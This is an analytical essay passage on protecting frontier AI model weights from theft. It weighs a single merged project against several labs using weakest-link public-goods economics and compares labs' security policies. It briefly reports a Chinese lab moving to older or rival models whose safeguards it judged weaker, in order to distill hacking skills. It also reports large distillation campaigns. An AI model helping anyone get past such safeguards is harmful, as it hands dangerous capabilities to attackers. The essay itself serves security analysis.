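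ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from many users getting past a model's safeguards. A promise to keep ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover some of the people most able to steal the weights.

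Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched research projects meant to find unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. Completing them does not commit the company to reaching SL4 by any date. It also publishes a roadmap of security goals and grades its own progress, but calls these goals public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic concedes in its policy that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

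Anthropic's firmest promises depend on its competitors and cover models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its protection matches theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to try hard to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

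None of these promises requires a delay when several labs are close together and one of them has weak security, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing. In terms of the game, it promises to be strict if it has no close rival or if all its rivals are strict, but leaves its choice open if any rival is light. This is a reasonable strategy for a coordination problem, but Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

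Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if responsible developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is plausible, and Google DeepMind has also tied the value of its security measures to adoption by the whole field. But a company that found SL4 too difficult or expensive would have its own reasons to turn it into a recommendation for everyone. GovAI says that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, so the change concerned future security.

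Anthropic's delay of its next model release in November 2026 is evidence that a lab can slow down even if its rivals don't. Anthropic said it wanted time to better protect its weights and improve its models' behaviour. According to Mathur, it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

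Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's models "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and he announced the training delay only 11 days after the company's stock market debut. A lab that cared only about its short-term position would probably not have done this. Still, six weeks is short compared with the years an SL5 site requires, and smaller research projects continued. Four days after the announcement, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was still at or just below SL3.

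### How competition can improve security

Labs have commercial reasons to protect their models. A foreign company with stolen weights could sell access for little more than the cost of running the model. If a lab expected a model to earn $20 billion and a theft would cost it a quarter of that, reducing the annual chance of theft from 20 to 5 percent would be worth $750 million a year. These invented figures would justify a large security department, but not a $40 billion site built mainly to prevent theft.

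Competitors can also copy one another's good practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei calling this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to build powerful AI while encouraging others to copy standards he considers far too low.

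The published policies give some support to Amodei's view. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had policies of this kind. Eleven covered the security of weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But sixteen companies had promised such policies at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so government pressure may explain part of the spread. A policy that covers weight security can still set a low standard, as Nevo's examples show.

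Forethought points out that competition produces safer systems only if customers want them and can recognize them. Customers can't easily judge a lab's protection against theft. A company that buys access to a model can't check whether the lab's air gap has a forgotten connection, and it probably worries more about its own data than about the lab's weights. Governments can demand security more effectively because they can inspect a lab before giving it a contract and can set legal standards. Published grades from independent auditors would help other customers and give labs the evidence of their rivals' security that they need to solve a coordination problem.

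### Whether one project escapes the pressure

A merger would remove the domestic race, though teams inside the project might still compete with one another. Forethought also notes that regulation could reduce racing between separate labs, so the benefit of merging depends on how well that regulation would work.

A single American project would still face foreign competition. Pooling computing power might increase its lead over China and reduce the pressure to hurry. But China might centralise its own development in response, and American bureaucracy might slow the project down. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it hard to accept delays for security. Amodei already makes this kind of argument about private labs, rejecting a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

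A foreign rival affects the choice differently from a domestic one, because it may also be the thief. Suppose that a project is nine months ahead, that a theft would eliminate its lead, and that strict security would cost two months but cut the chance of theft from 40 to 10 percent. Strict security would save an expected 2.7 months (0.3 × 9), which is more than the delay. With a lead of only six months, the saving would be 1.8 months, and a project that cared only about staying ahead would choose light security. (These numbers are invented.)

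Some analysts think the United States can slow AI development and stay ahead of China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than its research lead of a few months. If he is right, fear of falling behind China is a weaker reason for light security than many people assume, whether there is one project or several labs.

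A single project would also lose the scrutiny that rivals provide. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, which prompted Anthropic's review. Some of the break-ins had gone unnoticed from April to late July 2026, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. A merged project would have had no domestic rival's accident to learn from.

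Competitors can also test one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The tests covered the models' behaviour, not how well the labs guarded them. But few organisations outside the frontier labs have comparable expertise, and Forethought warns that a single project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose its mistakes.

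A government could partly replace this scrutiny with tests of its own. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. The owner would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly. The testers could compare several labs by how many attacks each stopped and how long each took to make repairs, but they could compare a single project only with its own past results, which the government might classify.

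## The theory of weakest-link public goods

Competition can lead a lab to choose light security. Proponents of a single project add that one such lab can undo the efforts of all the others. This claim comes from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they helped pay for them.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so an owner with a high dyke is no safer than the neighbour with the lowest one. Protection from the sea is therefore a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the smallest contribution anyone makes.

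### Three ways in which efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a walled city to illustrate this rule and two others.

- Sum: safety depends on everyone's total effort. The builders all work on one wall, and its strength depends on how much work they do altogether.
- Minimum, or weakest link: safety depends on the smallest effort. The wall varies in height, and the attackers climb over at the lowest point.
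- Maximum, or best shot: safety depends on the largest effort. The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

For AI labs, the minimum rule would fit theft if every lab held equally valuable secrets, and the maximum rule would fit an attempt to sabotage all the labs.

Hirshleifer found that the minimum rule makes people contribute too little much less often than the sum rule does. Under the sum rule, an owner can save money by relying on his neighbours' work, but under the minimum rule, an owner who lowers his own dyke also lowers his own protection, so he gains nothing by free riding. Free riding is worst under the maximum rule, because one contributor is enough and everyone hopes it will be someone else.

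### Two owners with different stakes

Varian applied these rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Two owners, A and B, each choose how much effort to make. Their efforts combine into a level of protection x, and the system then works with probability P(x). Varian leaves the function P general. For a worked example, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that the first units of effort help most and no amount of effort makes the system perfectly safe. Each unit costs 1, and a working system is worth 20 to A and 5 to B. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

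As in the Gordon–Loeb model, an owner should stop adding effort when the benefit of the last unit equals its cost. At protection level x, extra effort raises the chance of success at a rate of e^(−x). If A were acting alone, he would stop where 20e^(−x) = 1, at about 3.00 units. The chance of failure, e^(−x), is then 1 in 20, so the system works 95 percent of the time. B would stop where 5e^(−x) = 1, at about 1.61 units, and the system would work 80 percent of the time.

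Under the sum rule, A supplies all 3.00 units, and the system works 95 percent of the time. B supplies nothing, since he already has more protection than he would pay for. Someone who counted both owners' benefits would stop where 25e^(−x) = 1, at 96 percent. The one-percentage-point gap arises because A ignores what the system is worth to B.

Under the minimum rule, A wastes his money if he does more than B, and B never wants to do more than 1.61 units. Up to that point, each owner's best choice is to match the other. Every common level from 0 to 1.61 units is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither owner gains by changing his own choice alone. The system may work from 0 to 80 percent of the time, depending on what the owners expect of each other.

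Under the minimum rule, the best joint choice is higher than even the owners' best equilibrium, because B ignores A's much larger benefit. Both owners must build each extra unit of protection, so it costs 2 in total and is worth building until the combined marginal benefit, 25e^(−x), falls to 2. That gives about 2.53 units each and a 92 percent chance of success. A single owner who received the whole benefit of 25 and needed only one system would pay 1 per unit and choose enough protection for a 96 percent chance.

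| Arrangement | Total effort | Chance of success | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, voluntary | 3.00 | 95% | 20.75 |
| Minimum rule, voluntary, best case | 3.22 | 80% | 16.78 |
| Minimum rule, best joint choice | 5.05 | 92% | 17.95 |
| One owner with one system | 3.22 | 96% | 20.78 |

The second and fourth rows have the same total effort, but the chance of success is 80 percent when that effort is split between two systems and 96 percent when it is concentrated on one.

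A merger that replaced both systems with one would raise net benefit by 4.00 over the best voluntary outcome. Only 1.17 of that comes from making decisions jointly, and the other 2.83 comes from having one fewer system to protect. If the merged owner kept both systems running, he would stop at 92 percent, which the two owners could also reach by agreement.

The gap between 80 and 92 percent exists only because A and B have different stakes. If the system were worth 12.5 to each, both would be willing to go up to 92 percent, which is also the best joint choice. Varian proves that any number of identical owners would likewise be willing to go up to the best joint level. Weakest-link protection is therefore a problem when some participants care less than others, when protection is more expensive for some, or when participants do not trust one another to contribute.

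Differences between owners matter more as their number grows. Suppose that a working system is worth 10 to each owner, and that each owner's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. One owner acting alone would accept a 15 percent chance of failure on average. With five owners under the sum rule, the owner with the lowest cost does the work, and the average chance of failure drops to about 12 percent. Under the minimum rule, the owner with the highest cost sets the level of effort, and the average chance of failure rises to about 18 percent.

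### Owners who can protect themselves

Some economists doubt that pure weakest-link goods are common. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that even on Hirshleifer's island an owner could build a dyke around his own land, including the inland boundary, and stay dry when his neighbour's half flooded. Wartime convoys, another popular example, did not always have to move at the speed of the slowest ship. They left ships with engine trouble behind, and the fast liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort.

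Self-protection takes more work than joint protection. Suppose two owners split a square island down the middle. If they protect it together, they need to build dykes along its four sides. If one owner encloses his own half instead, he builds the equivalent of three sides, and his neighbour can use the inner wall and build only two, for a total of five. The joint project saves a fifth of the work even if it doesn't change the owners' incentives. Whether AI labs can protect themselves separately in this way depends on how much their secrets overlap.

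### Larger groups and laboratory experiments

When there are many equilibria, the outcome depends on what people expect of one another. In a simple textbook game that Brooks describes, each player can pay 1, and each receives 2 if everyone pays. With two players, this is the coordination problem that two labs can face over strict security, and each needs only to think the other more likely than not to pay. In a group of five, a player needs to be about 84 percent confident in each of the other four. In a group of 15, he needs to be about 95 percent confident in each of the other 14. (These figures assume that the players decide independently.)

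Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) conclude in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* that in a large group the slightest rumour of one defection can destroy cooperation. They also let participants buy self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces their own losses whatever the others do. Suppose a participant expects to lose 10 without protection, full protection costs 4 and full self-insurance costs 6. By their formula, everyone switches to insurance if anyone starts with less than two-thirds of full protection. Backups can restore files destroyed by a saboteur but can't undo a theft.

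*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on how group size affects weakest-link games. In each round, every participant secretly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each participant earned 20 cents more for every level added to the group's lowest choice and 10 cents less for every level added to their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, compared with $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A participant who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

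In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who played repeated rounds together reached 7. The incentives were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the difficulty of trusting a large group. The number of frontier labs lies between these two sizes. Unlike the participants, labs can talk to each other, but they find it much harder to observe each other's effort.

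It helps if contributors can see what others have done. Varian shows that if one owner moves first and the other can observe his choice, the minimum rule has only one equilibrium, the best voluntary one. In the worked example, A would supply 1.61 units, knowing that B would match him, and the system would work 80 percent of the time. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), by Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison, tested all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory when participants moved in turn, but participants made only partial progress towards the ideal when they moved simultaneously.

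People who understand weakest-link security can end up less protected than people who don't. *Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues) compares naive participants, who ignore the others when deciding whether to protect themselves, with experts, who understand that one defector makes everyone else's effort useless. Each participant's possible loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and participants know only their own. If protection costs 0.1, each naive participant buys it 90 percent of the time, and a group of six is fully protected about 53 percent of the time. If all six are experts, the paper's formula gives no equilibrium in which anyone buys protection, because each expert worries that another will have too little at stake to buy it. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) also finds that when people don't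 know each other's costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient.

### Tipping

Careless neighbours can reduce the value of one's own security without making it worthless. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) calls this problem interdependent security. Its main example is an airline that checks its own passengers' luggage but accepts unchecked bags from other airlines. By Heal and Kunreuther's account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 started its journey with a less careful airline in Malta.

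They also apply the model to computer networks. Suppose three computers share a network, and a virus that enters one can spread to the others. An infection costs each owner 1,000. Computers 1 and 2 each have a 10 percent chance of letting a virus in, and computer 3 has a 50 percent chance. An owner who buys protection stops viruses from entering through his own computer, but not through the other two.

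If nobody else has protection, computer 1 has a 55 percent chance of catching a virus from the others. Protection helps its owner only in the other 45 percent of cases, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.45 × 1,000 = 45. At a price of 85, the owner does not buy it, and neither does the owner of computer 2. But if the owner of computer 3 buys protection, the other two computers' chance of catching a virus from elsewhere falls to 10 percent. Protection is then worth 90 to each of their owners, and both buy it.

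Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. The change can also spread one owner at a time, which they call a cascade. If protection for computer 2 cost 95 instead of 85, its owner would wait until computer 1 was also safe. Protection would then be worth 100 to him, and he would buy it too.

A government can use tipping by focusing on a few participants. If each participant is equally likely to pass trouble on to any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of those who pose the greatest risk to others. In the example, a subsidy to the owner of computer 3 would protect all three computers.

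Attackers who look for weak targets make tipping easier still. As more airlines improve their checks, terrorists concentrate on the remaining ones, which then have more reason to improve. Heal and Kunreuther think this generally increases investment in security.

### When only the least protected suffers

In the "weakest target" game that Grossklags and colleagues propose, the attacker always hits the least protected participant and leaves everyone else unharmed. A spammer looking for any computer to send junk mail from behaves roughly like this. Under the weakest-link rule, participants want to match the least protected participant, but in this game they want to be slightly better protected than that participant.

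The result is an arms race with no stable end. If everyone has the same protection, each participant can escape attack by spending slightly more than the others. Spending rises until one participant decides safety is no longer worth the money and gives up. The others can then cut their spending to almost nothing and remain safe, and the race begins again.

In the only equilibrium, participants choose their spending at random. Suppose there are two participants, a successful attack costs the victim 10, and neither can buy insurance. Each spends a random amount between 0 and 10, or 5 on average, and still suffers the attack half the time, which costs another 5 on average. Each therefore loses 10 on average, the same as if it had spent nothing and been certain to be the victim.

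A central planner could save most of this money by leaving one participant unprotected and telling the others to spend a token amount. The planner could also build a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to attract attackers. In this example from Grossklags and colleagues, central control makes everyone better off on average by reducing spending on security.

If strong protection can defeat the attack on the weakest participant, everyone may instead choose full protection, as long as it costs each of them no more than insuring against the loss. The race restarts if insurance is cheaper for even one participant.

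In the weakest-target game, competition between possible victims increases security spending, although much of that spending may only redirect the attacker to another victim. Which game describes AI labs depends mainly on whether a theft from one lab harms the others.

### One defender with many targets

A merger puts one owner in charge of security, but that owner may still have many places to defend. Clark and Konrad (2007) studied a defender who must hold every target against an attacker who needs to capture only one, as Fultz and Grossklags explain in *Blue versus Red*. At each target, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources both sides commit there, so the side that commits less can still win. Clark and Konrad found that the attacker should attack every target.

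*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) assumes that luck plays no part, so the side that commits more to a target always wins it. Neither side knows beforehand what the other will do. The attacker then attacks at most one target, chosen at random. The defender can make a second attack pointless by choosing an unpredictable level of defense and applying it equally to every target, because if the attacker's strongest attack fails, a weaker attack elsewhere would fail too.

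The outcome depends on a measure of the defender's relative strength. If the defender values holding all n targets at D and the attacker values capturing one at A, it is

α = D/(n·A)

When α is above 1, the attacker attacks with probability 1/α. When α is below 1, he always attacks, and the defender leaves everything undefended with probability 1 − α, because a full defence costs too much to be worth mounting every time. The table shows the results for invented values of D = 100 and A = 20.

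| Targets | Chance of an attack | Chance that the attacker wins | Defender's average spending | Defender's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 25 | 0 |

With ten targets, the defender spends less than with five because he gives up half the time. A merged project that kept its model weights at five sites would still be in the third row. It would move to the first row only if it put all the weights in one place and the prize there stayed at 20. If the single site became five times as valuable to the attacker, α would be 1 again and the defender would gain nothing from closing the other four.

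The comparison is reversed for a saboteur who must destroy every target to succeed. With the same values, he attacks 20 percent of the time and wins 10 percent of the time when there is one target, but attacks 4 percent of the time and wins 2 percent of the time when there are five.

Kovenock and Roberson tested both models in an experiment with Roman Sheremeta. When the larger force always won, attackers chose a single random target more than 80 percent of the time, as predicted. When luck played a part, they should have attacked every target, but they did so less than 30 percent of the time and attacked just one almost 45 percent of the time. People thus seem to prefer concentrated attacks even when spreading their forces would work better.

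In the models so far, the attacker gains nothing from a second success. Fultz and Grossklags consider an attacker who profits from every victim but risks a fine on each attempt. If each attack carries a 10 percent chance of getting caught, five attacks carry a 41 percent chance. Because the risk grows more slowly than the profit, the attacker targets either everyone or no one.

### The remedies and their costs

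The cheapest way to raise protection depends on why it is low. If the participants have similar stakes and costs but don't trust each other to invest in protection, inspections can give them evidence that the others will do so, as can one participant visibly investing first. Neither requires a subsidy or merger.

Evidence does not help when one participant cares less about the outcome. Suppose that, in Varian's model, success is worth 20 to owner A and 5 to owner B. Moving from the best voluntary outcome, an 80 percent chance of success, to the joint optimum of 92 percent would leave A 1.48 better off and B 0.32 worse off, so A could compensate B and still gain. For B to choose the higher level, a subsidy would have to cover 60 percent of the cost of his last unit of effort. Subsidizing all his effort at that rate would cost 1.52, slightly more than A gains. The subsidy would cost only 0.55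 if it applied just to effort beyond what he would have made anyway.

A subsidy is cheap when only one or two participants lag slightly behind and everyone knows who they are and what they would have spent without it. It becomes expensive when many participants lag, or when some hold back in the hope of a subsidy.

A legal minimum, or floor, of 2.53 units would produce the same 92 percent without any payments. Varian proposes enforcing a floor through a negligence rule, under which an owner pays the other's losses from a system failure only if he fell short of the standard. Making one owner pay the other's losses regardless of care doesn't generally work here, because the compensated owner has no reason to make any effort, and under the minimum rule his lack of effort leaves both unprotected.

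A floor works best when there are many similar participants and inspectors can measure what each one does. It can be too demanding for a participant with little at stake. If B valued the system at 2 instead of 5, the joint optimum would be about 2.40 units each, and B would spend 2.40 for a benefit of only 1.82. He would do better to shut down. That would also raise the total net benefit from 15.2 to 16.0, because his system costs more to protect than it is worth. A could therefore profitably pay him to shut down.

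A merger is the best remedy when one system can replace several. In the original example, it would be worth 2.83 more than a subsidy or a floor, before subtracting any losses from merging. Those could include disruption, slower work and having no backup if someone sabotages the only system. If the losses exceeded 2.83, or if the merged owner had to keep both systems running, a floor or a subsidy would be better.

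## Whether the least secure lab sets the level for all

Google DeepMind accepts that one careless competitor can undo much of a careful lab's work. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions are worth much less to society unless the rest of the field adopts them too. The current version of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), goes further, saying that some of the company's measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

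Critics of Forethought's research note argue for a single project. They doubt that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because the least secure would set the level of security for all. Defenders of several projects reply that the weakest lab only has to keep out the attackers who matter, even if a single project could be better protected.

If the critics are exactly right, the security of frontier AI is a weakest-link good, like the dykes around Hirshleifer's island. Four conditions would have to hold for this to be the case.

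1. The labs' models are nearly equal, so a thief doesn't care which one he gets.
2. One stolen copy is enough for his purposes.
3. He can find out which lab is the weakest.
4. Stealing the weights is the cheapest way to get what the model can do.

The claim can also become an excuse for weak security. Google DeepMind allows itself to treat a model's protection as adequate if it matches what other developers give similar models. It may also lower its recommended security level when publicly available models with weaker security are about as capable. Both rules make sense if extra protection at one lab achieves nothing. But if every lab followed them, all could settle at a low level of security, with each truthfully saying it was no worse than the others.

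### The chance of at least one theft

If n labs have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of losing their weights in a given year, and what happens at one lab doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Five labs at 10% each | 41% |
| One project at 20% | 20% |
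| Four labs at 5% and one at 40% | 51% |
| The same five, after the weak lab improves to 5% | 23% |
| The same five, after the four strong labs improve to 2.5% | 46% |
| The four strong labs, after the weak one closes | 19% |

If five labs each have a 10 percent risk of theft, a single project with twice that risk is still only about half as risky as the five together. To match it, each lab would have to cut its risk to about 4.4 percent.

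When one lab is much weaker than the rest, improving it helps more than improving the others. Taking one percentage point off the weak lab's risk lowers the total risk by 0.81 points, compared with 0.51 points for a strong lab. Improving the strong labs still helps. Halving their risk lowers the total from 51 to 46 percent, whereas it would change nothing if the weakest lab alone determined the outcome.

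The last row of the table weakens the case for a merger. If the weak lab closes, the other four together are slightly safer than the single project. If it catches up with the others, the five are only slightly riskier than the single project. In this example, most of the danger comes from the weak lab, and much less comes from having several labs.

These results assume that thefts are independent. If the only way in were a flaw shared by all five labs, a thief would rob all of them or none, and five labs at 10 percent each would have a combined risk of only 10 percent. If a thief always stopped after one success, no two labs would lose their weights in the same year, and the combined risk would be 50 percent. For the group with the weak lab, these extremes give 40 and 60 percent, so a single project at 20 percent is safer than that group however the labs' risks are related.

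### How close the labs' models are

The leading American labs' models perform very similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares them by Elo rating, a score calculated from people's votes between models. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 1,449 and 1,424, and people would still prefer DeepSeek's answer to Anthropic's about 39 percent of the time.

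These ratings probably make the models look more alike than they are for a thief's purposes, because many ordinary questions don't need a frontier model, while a thief may want one for hacking or research. But harder tests also put the leading labs close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

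The lead was still changing hands in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had announced in October but not yet released to the public, came first on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, he reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. A thief who stole from any of these three companies would get a model at or near the frontier.

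Labs further behind are less useful to a thief because anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief therefore has little reason to steal a general-purpose model more than about four months behind the leader, since he could download an equally good one for free.

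Four months is probably an underestimate. Edwards and Emberson could include only models with enough public test results, and leading labs sometimes hold back their best ones. A lab that seems to be five months behind may have an unreleased model that is well ahead of anything a thief could download.

### What one stolen copy is worth

A thief who wants a model to spread needs only one copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They also lose control when a thief puts stolen weights online, and excellent security at other labs can't get the copy back.

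A state that keeps the stolen model for itself gains only a temporary advantage. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by about four months, its rivals will be able to download an equally good model within about that time, and the labs will have better ones. To stay at the frontier by theft alone, the state would have to keep stealing. A lab that suffers one theft but quickly shuts the thief out is therefore a smaller problem than a lab that a spy can rob for years, but the two count the same if we measure only the chance of at least one theft.

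Algorithmic secrets fit the weakest-link picture less well, because labs don't all know the same things. Suppose that each of five labs uses ten important methods, four that all the labs share and six of its own. There are then 34 methods in total, and a thief who takes everything from one lab gets 29 percent of them. The weakest lab puts the four common methods at risk, but the other labs' own methods are only as exposed as those labs are. A merged project whose researchers all shared their ideas would put all 34 methods within reach of a single theft. (These numbers are invented.)

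### Whether a thief can find the weakest lab

Knowing which lab is weakest matters most to a thief who can make only one attempt. If a theft has a 5 percent chance of success at each of four labs and a 40 percent chance at a fifth, a thief who picks a lab at random has a 12 percent chance, and one who knows which lab is weakest has a 40 percent chance. A single project where a theft has a 20 percent chance of success is less secure than the five labs against a thief who picks at random, but much more secure against one who knows the weakest lab. A state that can attack all five doesn't need to know which is weakest, and has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

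Some evidence suggests that intruders compare labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to imitate the company's models by distillation, or training on their answers. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and to another American lab's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

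Zhipu's employees could test those safeguards by using the models. A thief can't test a lab's guards and internal networks as easily, and risks being detected by trying. But the case supports the idea that determined people look for the easiest of several similar targets. It also shows that the easiest target may be an older product of the same company, so a merged project that sold several models would still have a weakest one.

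A thief can learn only a little from published commitments. The table draws on METR's December 2025 comparison, updated for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose policies have since changed.

| Developer | Main commitments on securing model weights |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2+ for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation; SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; SL4 for models that automate it, which the whole field must adopt |
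| Anthropic | ASL-3 or better, which covers criminals, most employees and states' untargeted hacking |
| OpenAI | Practices such as access management, secure development and audits for highly capable models |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker |
| Meta | At high risk, access for a core research team; at critical risk, access for a few experts |
| Microsoft | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; at critical risk, its strongest safeguards |
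| Amazon | Protection against unauthorised access, based largely on its existing cloud security |
| G42 | At its top levels, resistance to concerted attempts that have state support |
| Magic | Protection against non-state attackers, and eventually against states |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to RAND's scale. It supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and practice attacks that imitate skilled hackers. The previous version of its policy recommended plain SL2 for the same models, so the company has raised its standard somewhat without a promise that others would follow.

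Nobody could confidently rank the labs from this table, because some use RAND's levels, some name the attackers they want to stop, and others list practices. Meta promises its protections at the critical level only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The strongest promises don't come from the companies with the most to steal. G42, an Emirati company, and Magic, an American start-up, both aim to resist states, but neither was among the six leaders in Stanford's ranking. xAI was second in that ranking and promised only to stop non-state attackers. Any lab's actual defences could be better or worse than it promises.

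Alibaba and DeepSeek were also among Stanford's six leaders, but neither is among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. Naver, a South Korean company, has a policy, but it doesn't cover the security of model weights.

A spy service could probe several labs' networks, approach their employees, and continue wherever it met the least resistance, rather than rely on policy documents. Keeping a lab's defences secret therefore protects better against a gang with only one chance than against a patient state.

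Secrecy may hinder governments more than thieves, because governments need to know which lab to help or press. In April 2026 US senators sent identical letters to nine companies, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They asked how each company vetted and monitored people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employed, and how many of those had access to its model weights. The letters also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese theft of their models and whether they had policies for reporting security threats to the government (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The recipients included Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two start-ups that aren't on METR's list. The senators asked for answers by 20 May.

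In September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their models' weights, and for details of their defences, Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters story. Khanna argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

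The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no full answer to either set of letters appears to be public. If the companies answered in confidence, the government could identify the weakest lab without telling thieves. Publishing a full ranking would put pressure on the labs at the bottom, but it would also show an attacker with only one attempt which lab is weakest. An auditor could avoid most of this problem by publishing only whether each lab met a minimum standard, provided nobody published a failing lab's result before it had time to improve.

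### Copying a model without breaking in

Alper notes that there are few known cases of weight theft, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs between February and August 2026 and gives volumes for five of them. The daily averages in the table are these volumes divided by the number of days.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
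|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two labs are SenseTime, which allegedly bought other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the volumes include only the activity it detected. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report, that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. This finding is probably not independent of the accusations, since the labs themselves are the main source of evidence about distillation.

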